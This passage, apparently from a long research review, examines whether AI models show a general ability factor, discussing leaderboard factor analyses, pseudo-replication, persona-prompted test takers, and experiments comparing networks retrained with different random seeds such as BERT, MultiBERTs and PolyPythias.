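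Kearns tested a different rival explanation, that the general factor is simply model size, by adding the number of parameters to the ordinary analysis as a cause of the factors. Kearns also stretched the score scale near its ends. This corrects for the limits on accuracy, which can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%, so a model near either limit may improve a lot while its score barely changes.

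With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the jointly explained variance. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor. But in Kearns's own results with only the stretched scale, the factor split almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale caused the split.

Kearns allowed the three factors to correlate with each other, and all of them rise with model size, so a general factor could still drive them, as in the hierarchical model. In a simpler comparison, Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicts on each task, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

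### Why the general factor may look too large

Krakauer measured the effect of release dates directly. The date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks, and competition mathematics scores rose by 34 points a year. After Krakauer subtracted the trend, the first component of these benchmarks fell from 90% to 77% for the same 19 models, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor without creating all of it. (Progress within a single training run can inflate a factor in the same way.)

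Model size has a comparable effect. It accounts for about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, and about half in both Kearns's first factor and Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, the general factor rose steadily with size. The factor specific to broad knowledge also rose, but those specific to difficult puzzles and graduate science hardly changed.

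Whether to control for model size when studying the general factor depends on the research question. Size should count as part of the answer to why some models are better at everything. But it is a confounder when studying whether arithmetic and reading depend on each other inside a network, because a larger network may improve at both for separate reasons.

Krakauer notes that all these models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their abilities may correlate because of the data rather than any common mechanism. Data that every model shares can't produce a correlation across models, because it doesn't vary between them, but differences in the amount of data can. Training on ten times as much internet text exposes a model to more mathematics, code and history, and probably to more of the benchmark questions.

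The samples also contain far fewer independent models than their sizes suggest. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned copies of a few base models (models that have only been pretrained), merges of several copies, or compressed versions with less precise weights. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, which means treating repeated measurements of nearly the same thing as independent cases. Suppose that 4,000 entries came from 40 base models, 100 from each, and that 80% of the variance in scores lay between base models. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.8), the entries would give about as much information as 50 independent models. The correlations would be much less certain than a sample of 4,000 implies, and parallel analysis would retain too many factors.

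Pseudo-replication can change the estimated factor structure as well as its precision. By the law of total covariance, correlations in a sample of related models mix differences between base models with differences among the descendants of each one, and a base model with hundreds of descendants counts hundreds of times. Hardy and colleagues found that models with a chat template, the formatting that goes with training to follow instructions, did much better on the factor specific to instruction following and worse on the factor specific to reasoning about stories. On a leaderboard with many such models, this common fine-tuning practice could produce a negative relationship between the two factors that might not exist among the base models.

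Researchers have handled this in different ways. Ilić and Gignac discarded about 85% of the entries before their analysis, while Kearns removed only the models with incomplete results. Hardy and colleagues kept the entries but adjusted for the person or group that submitted each model when estimating the effects of size and fine-tuning. Submitters accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, roughly twice as much as architecture. The three studies are not independent, because they all used the same leaderboard, which covers only openly available models.

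### Prompted copies as test takers

There seems to be no published factor analysis of one model's ability scores under many prompts. Questionnaire studies come closest. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gave copies of each model different personas and had them answer the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire for people. It then ran a factor analysis with the copies as rows and the questionnaire's statements as columns. If the copies behaved like people, statements about the same trait would load on one factor. Using one factor per trait fitted badly for every model tested. Dividing each trait into three narrower factors improved the fit for Llama 2 and worsened it for all the other models.

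The same data produced acceptable reliability scores, but the researchers dismissed them as meaningless because the factor model behind them didn't fit. Prompted copies can thus answer consistently enough to look like a normal group of respondents even though their answers have a different structure.

Using many personas doesn't solve the problem. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) used 1,000 personas based on people who took part in a BBC personality survey, but could not recover the five personality traits from the answers. Hsu and colleagues had more success with simulated Taiwanese students, perhaps because each persona included a real student's full answers to another questionnaire, though their models were also newer.

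Sample size means little in this design, because researchers can write as many prompts as the analysis requires. *LMLPA* (2024) used 250 system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) with GPT-4-Turbo to satisfy a rule of thumb of five respondents per item for its 44-item questionnaire. Pseudo-replication can occur here too. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) repeated the same personas with different instructions, which it lists as a limitation.

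Some researchers give ability tests to prompted copies of a model, usually to find out how difficult exam questions will be for real students. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) has a model play students of varying ability who answer multiple-choice mathematics questions. It then fits a statistical model that gives each simulated student one number for ability and each question one for difficulty. This assumes a single factor, so the method can't show how many there are.

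These studies also show how hard it is to make a capable model perform badly in a realistic way. Models that were weaker at mathematics were often better at imitating struggling students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that simulated test takers tend to differ from one another less than real ones do, and that nearly all of them get the easy questions right. When nearly everyone succeeds on a test, its scores have almost no variance, so its correlations with other tests are mostly noise.

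Imitating low ability also requires making the mistakes a person would make, not just scoring low. For example, when asked how much dirt is in a hole that measures 3 feet in every direction, many people multiply the three numbers and answer 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt. A model imitating a person who doesn't stop to think should make this particular mistake. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) uses questions of this kind to test whether personas keep the abilities, and the links between abilities, that the researcher assigned to them. According to the paper, earlier work had shown that prompts can steer a model but had not established that these links survive.

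### What a prompt can and cannot vary

A prompt can change how much of its ability a model uses. The clearest case is an instruction to reason step by step, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes this instruction among five prompt variants for its reasoning tasks. The other variants reword the question, put the instruction before it, or add three worked examples. If some copies of a model reason step by step and others don't, their scores on several reasoning tests will probably rise and fall together, and the resulting factor would reflect the instruction.

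Five prompt variants are too few rows for a factor analysis, and a variant doesn't always make the same change on every test. One adds step-by-step reasoning on reasoning tasks but changes only the answer format on other tasks. The analysis needs many prompts that apply unchanged to all the tests, so that each row represents one test taker. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) comes closer to the necessary scale, with 26 types of paraphrase, 120 tasks and five models, but it was designed to measure how sensitive the models are to wording.

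A prompt can also change the style and format of the answers. Schwager and colleagues separately varied the wording of the persona, the task instructions, the wording of the question and the answer-option symbols. In most of the 13 models, changing the instructions or the symbols changed the answers more than rewording the persona or the question. On a multiple-choice ability test, a preference for one symbol could raise or lower several scores at once without any change in ability.

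Random sampling adds a third source of variation. The questionnaire example in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses 100 runs of GPT-4 with the same prompt that differ only in the random choice of words. For ability tests, the null result in Ali's repeated passes suggests that such runs contain little or nothing for a factor to explain.

Personas can make ability scores vary much more, but the researcher's choice of personas then determines how the scores correlate. Suppose half the copies play a strong student and half a weak one, and the strong students score 20 points higher on average on every test. The persona then contributes a variance of 100 to each test. If each test also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25), every pair of tests correlates at 100/125, or 0.8. A factor analysis would find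 a general factor that explains 80% of the variance, all of it from the instruction. If half the copies had instead played a poet who is bad with numbers and half an accountant who dislikes books, arithmetic and reading would have correlated negatively in the same network.

Real persona prompts are usually less explicit, and the model fills in the missing details. If a prompt says only that a student is good at arithmetic, the model may also make the student good at reading, because the two often go together in its training text. The correlations across personas would then reflect what the model has learned about people rather than how its own abilities are related.

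Prompts don't change a model's weights, so apart from any facts or worked examples in the prompt, every prompted copy draws on the same stored knowledge and skills. Suppose arithmetic and reading improve together during training because they use the same parts of the network. Every prompted copy has had the same training, so this link may not show up in their scores. To detect it, a study needs networks whose training turned out differently.

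## Retraining experiments with identically trained networks

Researchers can produce identically trained networks by repeating the same training procedure with new random seeds. By 2018 several groups had tried this with small networks and artificial tasks. In one experiment, 50 networks all scored above 99% on ordinary test questions, but their scores on a new kind of question ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then ran this kind of experiment with BERT on real English.

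### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT, changing only the fine-tuning seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

The task was natural language inference, in which the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training pairs and the ordinary test pairs both came from a large collection called MNLI. Researchers call test data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and test data from a different source out-of-distribution.

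A network can do well on MNLI without much grasp of grammar. When the first sentence in a pair implies the second, the two tend to share many words, so a network that only checks for shared words will often be right. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words to describe different events. McCoy and colleagues used a set of such pairs called HANS as a stress test, which is a test set built to show which of several possible rules a network has learned.

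HANS covers three shortcuts. For each, it includes pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the 100 networks.

| Shortcut: the first sentence implies... | Pair on which it fails | Accuracy where it works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 93–98% | 5–55% |
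| any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 98–100% | 1–14% |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 96–100% | 3–24% |

On the MNLI test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer to 93% of the questions on average. On HANS, most of the variation was in one of the six categories, the sentence pairs on which the shared-words shortcut fails, where accuracy averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 12 points. Within that category, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%.

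This spread is far too large to come from luck on particular questions. Accuracy on subject–object swaps had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Even if HANS contained only 100 such pairs, luck would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

The average for a category can hide variation inside it. In the last row of the table, accuracy on one kind of pair ranged from 14% to 70% across networks. In one such pair, "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" doesn't imply that the senators ran. The other kinds of pair in that category varied less, so the average moved little. On some tests, every network failed. None scored above 4% on passive sentences that break the shared-words shortcut, which leaves almost no variance to correlate.

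### Underspecification

McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were also repeated with new seeds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues checked this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) and ran similar experiments on image classifiers and medical models. In the version published in 2022, they call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different networks that do equally well on the ordinary test. That test uses data from the same distribution as the training data, so the procedure does not favour networks that would also do well on data from other distributions.

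D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an epidemic model. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. An outbreak with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and one with β = 0.4 and *D* = 5 both grow at 0.2 per day, so forecasters can't tell them apart from early case counts. At the peak, however, 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first outbreak and 15% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting guess for *D*, much as a network's behaviour on a stress test depends on its seed.

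Underspecification makes networks trained with different seeds differ from one another, unlike the more familiar kind of failure in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Ink predicts cancer in such images, so retraining with another seed should give a network with the same fault. A fault that every seed shares has no effect on the correlations across seeds.

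Mehrer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the internal responses of their image classifiers. Training required each network to separate ten categories of image, but not to arrange the images within a category in any particular way. In the final layer, pairs of networks shared 88% of the variance in distances between category averages, but only 44% of the variance in distances between individual images. The networks became less alike as training improved their accuracy. Changing the starting weights had about as large an effect as training on a completely different set of images from the same categories.

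### Image classifiers under stress

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a much larger pretrained network, Big Transfer, 30 times, varying the fine-tuning seed and the method for drawing the starting weights of the newly added layer. All the networks classified ImageNet's test photographs, severely corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

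| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on each kind of corrupted image. The correlations between accuracies on different kinds of corruption were also weak, and all the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

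The two sets of weak correlations need different explanations because the scores differ in reliability. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photographs, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points, and the observed one was 0.11. D'Amour and colleagues also simulated networks whose errors fell at random, and these varied about as much as the real ones. The ordinary scores therefore contain little or no real difference between seeds that could correlate with anything else.

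Luck could explain at most 0.18 of the 2.4 points on pixelated images, so those scores have a reliability above 0.99, and the contrast scores have a reliability of about 0.97. The weak correlation between the two scores is therefore good evidence that a seed can handle pixelation well and contrast badly. However, with 50 networks the correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so a true correlation of 0.2 or so could easily be missed.

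Results can also vary more on a stress test because it has fewer questions. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions, and accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four skin types they checked, and it looked systematic only for type IV, which had 798 images. The result was clearer for ten copies of a classifier for eye disease, whose performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

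Even a real advantage on one test set may not carry over to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, which measures how often a mathematical proof guarantees that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer. Across seeds, scores on two test sets correlated at 0.97 or higher for handwritten digits, but as low as 0.31 for an image collection called Mars Frost.

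### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times per task. This gave them 100 classifiers for each task, in five families of 20. (MultiBERTs and PolyPythias later provided many more pretraining seeds for other researchers to use.)

They summarised the effect of pretraining with the F statistic. With families of 20, F is 20 times the variance of the family averages, divided by the variance within families. If the pretraining seed had no effect, F would be close to 1. The share of the total variance that comes from the pretraining seed is roughly (F − 1) / (F + 19). The last column of the table gives this share for a selection of their results.

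| Test | F | Share from pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 1.7 | 3% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 20.2 | 49% |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% |
| Reasoning about numbers | 12.0 | 36% |
| Sentences with spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 49.0 | 71% |
| Reliance on gender in the pronoun task | 7.9 | 26% |

The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed both clearly matter. On HANS, most of the variation comes from fine-tuning, which fits the wide range of scores that McCoy and colleagues found with a single pretrained BERT. On spelling errors, more than half of the variation comes from pretraining. These shares are rough because five pretraining seeds are too few to estimate a variance well.

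Pretraining may matter more for other behaviour, such as which requests a model refuses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with a billion weights each. The pattern of refusals correlated 0.98 between copies from one pretraining run, 0.81 across pretraining seeds and 0.78 across training data recipes.

The effect of a seed can also be as large as the difference between published models. D'Amour and colleagues scored the five pretrained networks on StereoSet, which tests whether a language model prefers sentences that fit social stereotypes. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. Two studies that each trained a single network could reach opposite conclusions about which recipe is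 better.

### Correlations among twelve stress tests

The 100 language-inference classifiers took twelve stress tests, so this is the closest of these experiments to a factor analysis across seeds. One test was HANS, with a single overall score. The other eleven came from a suite that Naik and colleagues published in 2018, which alters ordinary questions in ways that shouldn't confuse a careful reader, such as misspelling a word or adding a meaningless phrase like "and true is true".

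Ten of the eleven tests form five pairs. Both tests in a pair make the same alteration, but one uses the kinds of text found in the training data and the other uses different kinds. Each figure in the table below is an average over the versions of two tests, calculated from the rounded correlations that D'Amour and colleagues report.

| | Antonyms | Length | Negation | Spelling | Word overlap | Numbers |
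|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.05 | | | | | |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.08 | | | | |
| Spelling | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 | | | |
| Word overlap | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.18 | | |
| Numbers | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| HANS | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The average correlation is 0.11, against 0.56 to 0.82 in several of the studies that compare different models. By a rough calculation from this table, the first principal component accounts for about 27% of the variance. Seven unrelated tests would give about 20% by chance with 100 independent networks, and that figure is probably higher here because the networks come from only five pretraining seeds. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the ways their networks can differ span "many dimensions". A good score on one stress test therefore gives little reason to expect that the same seed will lead to a good score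 on another.

Noise explains only some of the weak correlations. The two tests in a pair are like two versions of one exam, so the correlation between them estimates their reliability. It was 0.8 for both antonyms and spelling, so correcting for noise would raise the correlation between antonyms and spelling only from 0.10 to about 0.13. For length it was 0.3, which suggests that the length scores are mostly noise or depend heavily on the kind of text. Their weak correlations with the other tests are therefore poor evidence about how the abilities relate.

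A narrow range of overall skill is a more serious possibility. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, so they hardly differed in whatever general skill at language inference it measures. That alone could weaken the correlations without any change in the factor structure. It is harder to explain this way why, in the table, negation correlates 0.45 with word overlap but 0.08 with length, although all three tests add meaningless text. Unequal loadings or noise could produce this gap, but a few narrow factors seem at least as likely.

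The correlations also pool pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, which could have different structures. Correlations between the family averages would be based on only five points.

D'Amour and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to 20 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained BERT. The networks rated how similar two sentences are, and each column held the ratings for one sentence pair. The first component accounted for 22% of the variation. With 20 networks there can be at most 19 components, so an even split would give each about 5%. Networks at opposite ends of the first component differed in how strongly they associated professions with gender. For example, only some networks rated a sentence about a man as very unlike the same sentence about a nurse. This is a real pattern in how seeds differ, but the sentences paired men and women with professions, so the analysis could hardly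 have found anything unrelated to them. The pattern also concerns variation within one narrow task rather than a link between abilities.

A theoretical result in the same paper gives one reason to expect many dimensions. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with fixed random first-layer weights. A small shift in the input data, chosen to harm one such network, roughly tripled its error but had very little effect on a network with different random weights, even though both did equally well on ordinary data. If each seed is vulnerable to a different shift, no single factor can describe which seeds are weak.

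Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, returned to the question with larger models, OPT and OLMo 2, with up to 32 billion weights. They compared checkpoints saved during fine-tuning rather than different seeds. They tested each checkpoint on HANS and six other out-of-distribution test sets for language inference, removed the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy could predict, and correlated the remainders. Two test sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The results give no sign of a common factor once in-distribution accuracy is removed, but many of the scores were close to the 50% that guessing would give, which leaves little real variation to correlate.

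### Seeds that fall into groups

In other experiments, identically trained networks split into a few distinct groups, and a single difference explains several test results. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers to decide whether a picture shows two identical objects or two different ones. The objects were squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs. They trained each network on one kind of object and tested it on the other three.

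One set of five networks learned from squiggles and differed only in the order of the training pictures. Most scored close to 100% on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, but one did much worse on all three. In another set, which had a different architecture and trained on handwritten characters, two of the five did much worse on all three. Within either set, the three scores would rise and fall together. This is weak evidence, because with only five networks, one outlier can create a correlation near 1, and the three tests measure the same skill with different pictures. None of the other pretrained networks that Tartaglini and colleagues tested this way showed such a clear split between high and low scores.

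Groups like these look like a factor to a factor analysis. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the networks belongs to one group, that the two groups' average scores on test *i* differ by *d*ᵢ, and that scores on different tests are unrelated within each group. The covariance between tests *i* and *j* is then

*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*ᵢ × *d*ⱼ

This is the one-factor model, in which the covariance between two tests is the product of one number for each test. The correlations therefore can't distinguish two kinds of network from a smooth range of ability. If one group is better at every test, all the loadings are positive and the factor is a general factor. If each group is better at some tests, one factor still accounts for all the correlations, but its loadings have mixed signs, so it isn't a general factor.

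The 100 BERTs of McCoy and colleagues are an example of mixed signs. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended the weights of pairs of these networks in different proportions. If the error rises for blends in between, a barrier separates the two networks; if it stays low throughout, they lie in the same region of low error. The networks formed two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between them.

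The 12 networks in the smaller group behaved as if they ignored word order. On pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails, they averaged 9.6%, against 30.1% for the larger group. The two groups scored almost the same on the ordinary MNLI test (83.9% for the smaller group and 84.4% for the larger). However, the smaller group was more likely to avoid the shortcut about clauses. Juneja and colleagues suggest that these networks never learned enough grammar to use it. Across all 100 networks, those that avoided the clause shortcut tended to do worse on the ordinary test and on most of the other stress tests.

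Based on the two averages and the spread within each group, group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails. The rest comes from differences within the groups, mostly within the larger one.

Juneja and colleagues also found that networks better at the pairs where a shortcut fails were worse at the pairs where it works. An overall HANS score combines the two, so these differences partly cancel. That may be one reason HANS scores correlated with almost nothing in the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues.

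The groups also do not appear in every task or model. Juneja and colleagues found two groups again among 100 BERTs fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, although the groups differed only slightly on the stress test (0.436 against 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1). Among 48 BERTs that judged whether sentences were grammatical, one network stood apart from the rest and did best on unfamiliar sentences. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups and did better on HANS. Better pretraining may therefore remove some of the variation between fine-tuning seeds.

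### Two-peaked scores

Identically trained networks can also fall into groups by score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the distribution of scores had two peaks, one for networks that had learned to add the longer numbers and one for networks that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

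A second experiment tested which rule networks learn for forming English questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks per recipe, each with a different seed, and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. A network scored 100% if it followed the correct rule and 0% if it followed the simpler one. In one recipe with six-layer networks, most scored about 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, the scores had a single peak around 70%.

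For their third experiment, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights, and replaced part of its final layers with random weights. They then continued its training 80 times on a mixture of news articles and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With 10% MMLU in the mixture, some networks scored near 0% because they never learned to give an answer in the required form. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU, all 80 networks scored around 25% or higher. Networks retrained from a version with 1.5 billion weights did so even at 10%.

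Zhao and colleagues still found two peaks when they repeated the analysis with loss, a continuous measure of how much probability a network gives to the correct answer. This suggests that the peaks don't come from scoring each answer as right or wrong, which counts near misses as wrong. Loss on the training text, however, had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so performance on ordinary text did not show that the seeds would split into groups on particular skills.

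Zhao and colleagues tested each population on a single skill, so their results can't show whether a seed that succeeds at one skill tends to succeed at others. If training determined each skill independently, the skills would be uncorrelated, even though the scores on each had two peaks. If one event in training determined several skills together, those skills would form a strong factor. This probably happened in the MMLU experiment. A network that never learned the answer format would score near 0% in history, physics and law alike, so a factor analysis of the subject scores would find a large general factor. That factor would mostly reflect whether networks had learned the answer format and would reveal little about how knowledge of the subjects is related.

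## Language model suites released with many seeds

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a language model dozens of times, but several groups have done so and released the models. Anyone can download these models, give them new tests, and treat them as a population for studying how abilities correlate across seeds.

### The suites

| Suite | Number of weights | Pretraining seeds | Saved copies per run | Public |
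|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | about 110M | 25 | the final network, plus 28 earlier copies for 5 runs | yes |
| Mistral (2021) | 124M and 355M | 10 runs over the two sizes | 600 | yes |
| Madaan and colleagues (2024) | 7B | 10 | 21 | no |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 per size | 154 | yes |
| DataDecide (2025) | 1B, with some smaller sizes | 3 for each of 25 data recipes | the final network and earlier copies | yes |
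| Safety-trained DataDecide models (2026) | 1B, with some smaller sizes | the same 3, each with 2 or more fine-tuning seeds | the final network | yes |

The figures for Mistral and for Madaan and colleagues come from van der Wal and colleagues, who compared earlier suites with their own. Mistral is a Stanford project that retrained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and is unrelated to the French company of the same name. Madaan and colleagues retrained a 7B version of Meta's Llama 2. Their models are by far the largest in the table, but outsiders cannot test them.

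Unlike models in the other suites, the MultiBERTs usually need fine-tuning before researchers can test them, because BERT learns to fill in missing words. Each score then depends on the fine-tuning seed as well as the pretraining seed. Models in the other suites predict the next word, as chatbots do, so researchers can test them straight after pretraining by checking which of several answers the model gives the highest probability.

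PolyPythias extends *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a single-seed suite of eight network sizes, from 70M to 12B weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Van der Wal and colleagues retrained five of the smaller sizes with nine new seeds each, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. They also released six extra networks with 160M weights, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the starting weights. Researchers can use these to separate the two things a pretraining seed controls, though with only three networks for each.

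DataDecide has 25 recipes, each a different choice of training text, with three seeds per recipe. Three seeds are too few to estimate a correlation within one recipe, but researchers can pool the recipes. After they subtract each recipe's average from its three networks, 75 − 25 = 50 independent deviations remain, about as many as 51 seeds of a single recipe would give. A correlation near zero would then have a standard error of about 0.14, against 0.2 for the MultiBERTs and 0.33 for one size of PolyPythias. Pooling assumes that seeds vary in the same way under every recipe, and three seeds are too few to check that for each recipe. DataDecide is the only public suite in the table with enough recipes and seeds to estimate both parts of the total covariance.

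Chang and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 75 networks with two different seeds, so the 150 safety-trained models also vary in their fine-tuning seed.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

A score averaged over 25 networks is still uncertain, because another 25 seeds or another set of questions would give a different average. Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs with a method called the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for both sources of uncertainty. A bootstrap is a standard way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected.

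Here are invented results for three seeds on four questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three networks score 75%, 25% and 75%, an average of 58%. The Multi-Bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw three seeds at random, allowing repeats. Suppose the draw is A, C and C.
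2. Draw four questions in the same way. Suppose the draw is 1, 3, 3 and 4.
3. Score the drawn seeds on the drawn questions. A gets 50% and C gets 75% both times, so the average is 67%.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages around 58% estimates how far 58% might lie from the recipe's true average, over all possible seeds and questions.

If each pretrained network has several fine-tuned versions, the method averages over them in every round. Sellam and colleagues proved that the spread is accurate when there are many seeds and many questions, at least for scores that are simple averages over questions.

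The same procedure can compare two recipes. Sellam and colleagues applied it to gender bias in identifying whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a network's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the real share of men and women in it. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, while accuracy stayed within a point or two of 63%.

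They first continued each network's pretraining on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. Each altered network had a known original, so they drew the same seeds for both versions in every round. This paired comparison removes the random variation that the two versions share. The average bias fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and bias rose in only one round in a thousand.

Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new networks on the altered text from the start. These had no matching originals, so the method drew seeds separately for the two groups. The new networks were less biased than the ones with extra pretraining (0.19 against 0.26), but the difference was reversed in 13% of the resampling rounds. That share fell to 0.5% when they drew new seeds and kept the questions fixed, and to 5% when they drew new questions and kept the seeds fixed. A researcher who ignored either source of chance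 would have been too confident in the result.

The Multi-Bootstrap does not carry over directly to factor analysis, because it estimates a recipe's average performance, while factor analysis needs the correlations across the recipe's seeds. Resampling the questions adds noise to scores that are already noisy, which pushes the correlations towards zero. Averaging over fine-tuned versions also discards the variation between fine-tuning seeds, which may have a structure of its own.

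### Similar accuracy, different answers

Sellam and colleagues also compared their 25 networks with Google's original BERT. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25, but it did better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and worse than all of them on SQuAD, a reading test. The original's training procedure differed slightly, so the seed may not explain these two results, but a study of the original alone would have misjudged the training recipe on both tasks.

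Networks with different pretraining seeds gave the same answer to about 90% of the MNLI test pairs, but only 82% of the HANS pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Networks that shared a pretraining seed and differed in fine-tuning agreed on 94% and 88% of these pairs, respectively. The pretraining seed therefore matters most on unfamiliar data, as it did in the earlier experiments with BERT.

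PolyPythias offers the same comparison without fine-tuning. Van der Wal and colleagues gave the networks eight multiple-choice tests, and within each size the final accuracy was broadly similar across seeds. They measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training, networks trained from other seeds had a kappa of about 0.5 with the original Pythia network of the same size. With four answer options and evenly spread guesses, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two networks choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

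That is much more agreement than their accuracy alone would produce. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the original network with 410M weights scored 52%. Two such networks would agree on about 35% of the questions, a kappa of 0.13, if their correct answers were independent and they chose at random among the wrong answers otherwise. Networks trained from different seeds clearly get many of the same questions right, but they disagree on more than a third of the set.

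These disagreements help a factor analysis only if they add up to a difference in test scores. If two seeds each correctly answer exactly 200 questions that the other gets wrong, their accuracy is the same. Van der Wal and colleagues' results on individual answers therefore don't show whether some seeds score higher than others on whole tests.

### Failed runs and the general factor

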